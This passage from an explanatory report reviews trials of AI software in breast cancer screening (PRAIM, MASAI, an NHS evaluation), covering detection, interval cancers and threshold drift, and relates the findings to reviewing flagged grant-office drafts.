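|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer, before correction | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Recalled women who had cancer, after correction | 17.9% | 14.9% |

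After correction, detection was 17.6 percent higher with the software (plausible range 5.7 to 30.8 percent). The recall rate was 2.5 percent lower, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The higher detection rate is the firmer result because it appears both before and after the correction. The recall result depends on the correction. Before the correction, the AI group had more recalls even though its exams were easier, so the reversal must come from differences between the radiologists who used the software often and those who seldom did.

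The researchers tested their method on a pretend intervention, in place of the software, that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8 percent. That is reassuring, but the correction can't account for anything a radiologist noticed in the images before choosing a viewer. Vara's staff also took part in the research.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never cause harm, so finding them can lead to needless treatment. Detection of these cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. To learn whether the extra detection helped, researchers have to see whether fewer cancers appear later, which Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine after two to three years of follow-up.

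### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish trial, MASAI, has those follow-up results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each exam, or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Under the rule described in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read exams with a score of 10.

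The main measure for the cases that got less review is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Women in Sweden are usually screened every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the trial's results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
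|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or higher | 38 | 48 |

The reading workload fell by 44 percent. If that figure counts readings, only about one exam in eight had a second reader.

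Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI support, but the plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore showed, as intended, that the new method was not meaningfully worse, but it did not show that the method reduced interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, also calls the reduction non-significant, though the panel expects AI-supported reading to have a place in screening.

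Some interval cancers aren't visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31 percent. If the Swedish share is similar, more careful reading could have prevented only about 0.55 of the control group's 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. An 18 percent rise in all interval cancers could then mean a rise of nearly 60 percent in the visible cancers that radiologists missed. The trial's best estimate is a decrease in interval cancers, but even with 106,000 women it is too small to rule out a substantial rise in missed cancers.

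The interval cancer rate also combines the exams with one reader and the exams with two, so better detection among high-scoring exams could hide an increase in misses among the others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI on archived exams. Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87 percent of the cancers found at screening but only 45 percent of the interval cancers, so more than half of the interval cancers would have had a single reader.

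At the Swedish control group's rates, about three-quarters of all cancers would be in the one-eighth of exams that get two readers. That is about six times the share that a random selection of exams would include, a much higher ratio than for the confidence triggers described earlier. With a newer version of the software, 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening scored 10, but the share of interval cancers scoring 10 did not rise. The update therefore improved the trigger mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

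MASAI is the closest thing to a full-scale comparison of targeted and blanket review, but in the targeted group the software also gave radiologists decision support. The trial can't separate the effect of that support from the effect of single reading, because no group had both two readers and the software's support on every exam.

Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, which had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Taken at face value, that is seven extra diagnoses for each interval cancer avoided. Most of the other six cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel takes a more favorable view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double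 Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), AI support increased sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ, which also makes needless diagnoses less of a concern than in PRAIM. But the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

### A threshold that went out of date

Both designs depend on a threshold that still suits the mammograms coming in. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested this in Britain's National Health Service in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They wanted to use Google's mammography software as an independent second reader. More people would review an exam when the software and the first human reader disagreed, so the software's threshold would determine how much extra review was needed.

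On archived exams from 115,973 women, the software found 54 percent of cancers and the first reader 44 percent. These figures look low because the researchers counted every cancer found over the next 39 months, including those found at the following screening. Kelly and colleagues estimated that using the software as the second reader would cut total reading time by 32 percent, even though the number of readings to settle disagreements would rise by 60 percent.

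They then ran the software at 12 London sites from November 2023 to February 2024, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using exams from around 2016. After about two weeks, the software was marking far more women for recall than the first readers were, so the researchers reset the threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first readers'.

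| | Software's recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold just met the target at the first service and missed it by more than three points at the second.

The software still ranked exams as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and the new data, but its scores had shifted. Any trigger with a fixed threshold faces this calibration problem. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to newer X-ray machines. Among the archived exams, the software recalled 10.9 percent of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3 percent of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women had changed.

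The team noticed the problem quickly because the software was flagging too many exams. A shift toward flagging too few would have been harder to recognize, since a falling recall rate could also mean fewer women had suspicious mammograms. Recall rates varied widely from week to week, and the 9,266 exams contained only 73 cancers found at screening. Random audits wouldn't solve this quickly, because a few hundred unflagged exams would usually contain no visible cancer.

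### From mammograms to other decisions

Researchers could evaluate these designs because screening programs later find out whether a reading was correct. A consensus conference or further imaging settles most suspicions, a biopsy settles most of the others, and some missed cancers appear as interval cancers within two or three years. The grant office would have to audit its unflagged drafts to learn what the Swedish researchers learned from follow-up.

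Radiologists are also unusually well placed to use an alert. They read hundreds of images a week, and when the software marks an area, they can look again and judge for themselves. PRAIM's result is therefore better evidence for alerts about a misread document than for alerts about a question that can't be answered from the file.

Alerts in PRAIM also had a safeguard against false corrections. An accepted alert led to a consensus conference before anyone contacted the woman, and the program recalled only half of the women concerned. This resembles the earlier suggestion that clerks get a colleague's agreement before they overrule a draft.

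Neither study supports letting clerks approve unflagged drafts without reading them. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, and two read every mammogram in PRAIM. The office's one-click approval is closer to the calculation in which nobody read the exams tagged normal, but no program in either study worked that way.

A "normal" tag also looks safer in breast screening than it would be elsewhere, because cancer is rare. Among PRAIM's tagged exams, radiologists found about one cancer in 7,700. If an equally good trigger tagged the same share of the grant office's drafts, where one in twenty is wrong, about one tagged draft in 1,000 would contain an error. But if the office checked its drafts against the facts, it could discover an outdated threshold much sooner than a screening service can. It would find 50 wrong drafts in every 1,000, while a screening program has to examine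 nearly 8,000 women to find 50 cancers.
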